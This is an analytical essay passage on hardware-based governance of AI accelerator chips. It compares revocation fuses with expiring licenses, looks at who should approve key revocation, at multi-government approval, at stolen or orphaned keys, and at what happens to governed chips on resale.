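An internet connection doesn't remove the delay. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* explains that connected devices can check revocation lists, while offline devices have to rely on a table of keys that the maker installed in advance. Using a list saves fuses, but the owner can block a list they don't want from reaching the chip. The chip could refuse to work without a recent list, but the list would then effectively be a license.

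### Licenses that expire by themselves

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expiring licenses are the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block any stop signal.

| Situation | Burning a revocation fuse | Letting a 30-day license lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative owner, online | Up to 30 days in the example above | Up to 30 days of operation |
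| Cooperative owner, offline | The same, plus a delivery | The same, but every renewal needs a delivery |
| Hostile owner | May never happen | Up to 30 days of operation |
| Thief has the key that signs licenses | Works after the update | Doesn't help, because the thief can issue new licenses |

The last row shows why an authority that issues licenses still needs a way to revoke keys. When a license expires, the chip loses its permission, but whoever holds the key keeps their power until the key is revoked.

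A license also needs an expiration date that the chip can enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having a regulator or counterparty sign a license that names the chip and an expiration date. The chip then needs a clock that the operator can't stop or set back, even while the power is off. This is hard to guarantee when the operator has physical control of the chip.

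The embedded off-switches use a counter, which avoids the need for a clock but makes the calendar date of expiry uncertain. A 720-hour allowance would last 60 days on a chip that runs half the time.

The off-switch design normally uses a random number to stop an owner from reusing a license. A variant for people who distrust the random number generator burns one fuse bit per license instead. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that daily licenses over five years would take 2,000 bits per license-checking block, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would need 20 million bits.

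Regular renewal can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a broken connection. The same paper recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time for repairs, and emergency delivery by satellite or physical disk. Petrie and Aarne note that licenses can travel by any channel, so an isolated data center could still get them.

### Who may burn the fuse

Caliptra leaves it to the chip maker to authorize fuse burning. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, describe burning fuses in the field as a way for owners to rotate or invalidate keys. For a governance key, this would let owners rotate or invalidate the key meant to restrain them.

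| Who has to agree | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Authority alone | It could burn every slot and stop the fleet |
| Vendor alone | Its government could order it to remove the authority's keys |
| Owner alone | It could use up the slots to escape control, if the chip runs without them |
| Any two of the three | The vendor and the owner could remove the authority together |
| All three | Any one of them could keep a stolen key in use by refusing |

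Revoking a key that already has a working successor does little harm, so the authority and either the vendor or the owner could approve it. Revoking the last usable key ends the authority's role or stops the chip, so it should need approval from all three. The boot ROM would have to enforce both rules, because the vendor and the owner could sign firmware that ignores them.

The authority should sign its part of the request with the successor key, since a thief could sign with the old one. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor has a related rule that revocation disables only keys with lower numbers than the active one. A thief who held the key in slot 1 could therefore revoke the key in slot 0 but not those in slots 2 and 3.

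An owner can still avoid or delay a rotation or revocation by declining to sign the release, leaving it uninstalled or keeping the machine running for months without a cold boot. The authority's best response is probably to renew licenses only for chips that prove they have made the change. Those chips would have to report their governance mask or counter in their attestation, but Caliptra doesn't report the vendor's masks today.

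A treaty could also control chips physically. Koopmanschap and Barten propose keeping every chip in a monitored facility, powering off hardware when its monitoring can't give enough assurance, and shutting down the whole site as a last resort. This would work against a defiant owner whose chips are at a known location. They consider hidden chips the harder problem, and only an expiring license would work on those, if its lock holds.

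The authority may be a group of governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run, and lists as an open question what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers one answer. All approvers must sign a rule change, and the new rules last for perhaps three months. A majority can extend the current rules, so no member can extract concessions by refusing to renew them.

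If five governments each have an independent 95% chance of signing on time, all five will do so only 77% of the time, but at least three will do so 99.9% of the time. Requiring only a majority therefore makes delays much less likely. It can't protect against secret approvals, though. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is simple to prove that someone signed an update but hard to prove that nobody did.

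### When no valid key is left

An authority can keep planned rotation from using up its keys by stopping at the last one. Theft of that key is harder to handle.

The chip should keep running if a third signer's key is stolen. That signer has lost its veto, but the vendor and the owner still have to approve the firmware, so the stolen key alone can't get malware onto the chip.

If a license key is stolen and the authority leaves it in place, the thief can license any chip. If the authority burns the key, every chip stops, including those of honest owners. Zeoli estimates that an H100 earns about $12,000 a year after running costs in its fourth to sixth years. If chips stopped after year four, their owners would lose about $24,000 per chip, or about $480 million for 20,000 chips.

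Owners would have a reason to use up a chip's keys if the chip then ran without restrictions. A compromise is to give the chip a permanent set of restrictive rules that apply once its license or ruleset expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this a baseline ruleset. The chip might work alone or in a small group, for example, but not in a cluster large enough for frontier training. This is much milder than the RAND version of offline licensing, which, according to Ansari, cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance.

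The owner would bear the loss by default, even if the authority had mismanaged the keys. The sales contract or the law that requires the key should therefore make the authority pay, which would also encourage it to ration its slots.

### When the authority disappears

A treaty body can lose its funding or its members, and an attacker could destroy its keys. If the body were a third signer of firmware, the chips would keep running but get no more security fixes, and if it issued licenses that the chips need to run, they would stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists deletion of the authority's keys as an attack that would disable chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

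If the authority closes in an orderly way, it can sign a last update that names a successor, since Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who approves later ones. If there is no successor, it can sign one that removes the license check. I think the chips should then run ungoverned, because otherwise a hospital whose machines had stopped would have nobody to appeal to, though the public would bear the risk of uncontrolled use.

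The members could prepare for a disorderly collapse of the authority by signing a release in advance and dividing it among several custodians, a majority of whom could publish it. But a state that wanted its chips free would then have a motive to break up the authority. Baseline rules could apply for a fixed period first, perhaps a year, to give the remaining members time to appoint a successor. The owners' chips would perform worse during that period.

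### When the chip changes hands

The governance key should stay in place when a chip is sold, because otherwise an owner could escape governance by selling its chips to a subsidiary. The authority's keys should therefore be stored in fuses, outside the record that ownership transfer rewrites. Hillier and Zhang want the minimum SVN to return to the vendor's baseline when a chip is sold, but resetting a governance counter this way would make retired operating keys valid again.

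The chip should stop, or fall back to baseline rules, until the buyer registers with the authority. The buyer bears the delay and will presumably pay less for the chip. If the buyer is in another country, its government may also object to the authority. Ansari thinks many states will reject concentrated power to disable chips remotely, so some used accelerators could be impossible to sell abroad legally.

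How much sellers would lose is uncertain. Princeton CITP argues that the companies able to power and cool used H100s are largely the same ones selling them, which suggests a small legal market. But Fortune reports strong Chinese demand, partly met by a black market, and those buyers would value an ungoverned chip most.

A buyer should also ask how many of the authority's key slots are still unused. With four slots and yearly rotation, a five-year-old accelerator has none left. If another key is stolen, the new owner's chip will either stop working or keep running under a key the thief also holds.
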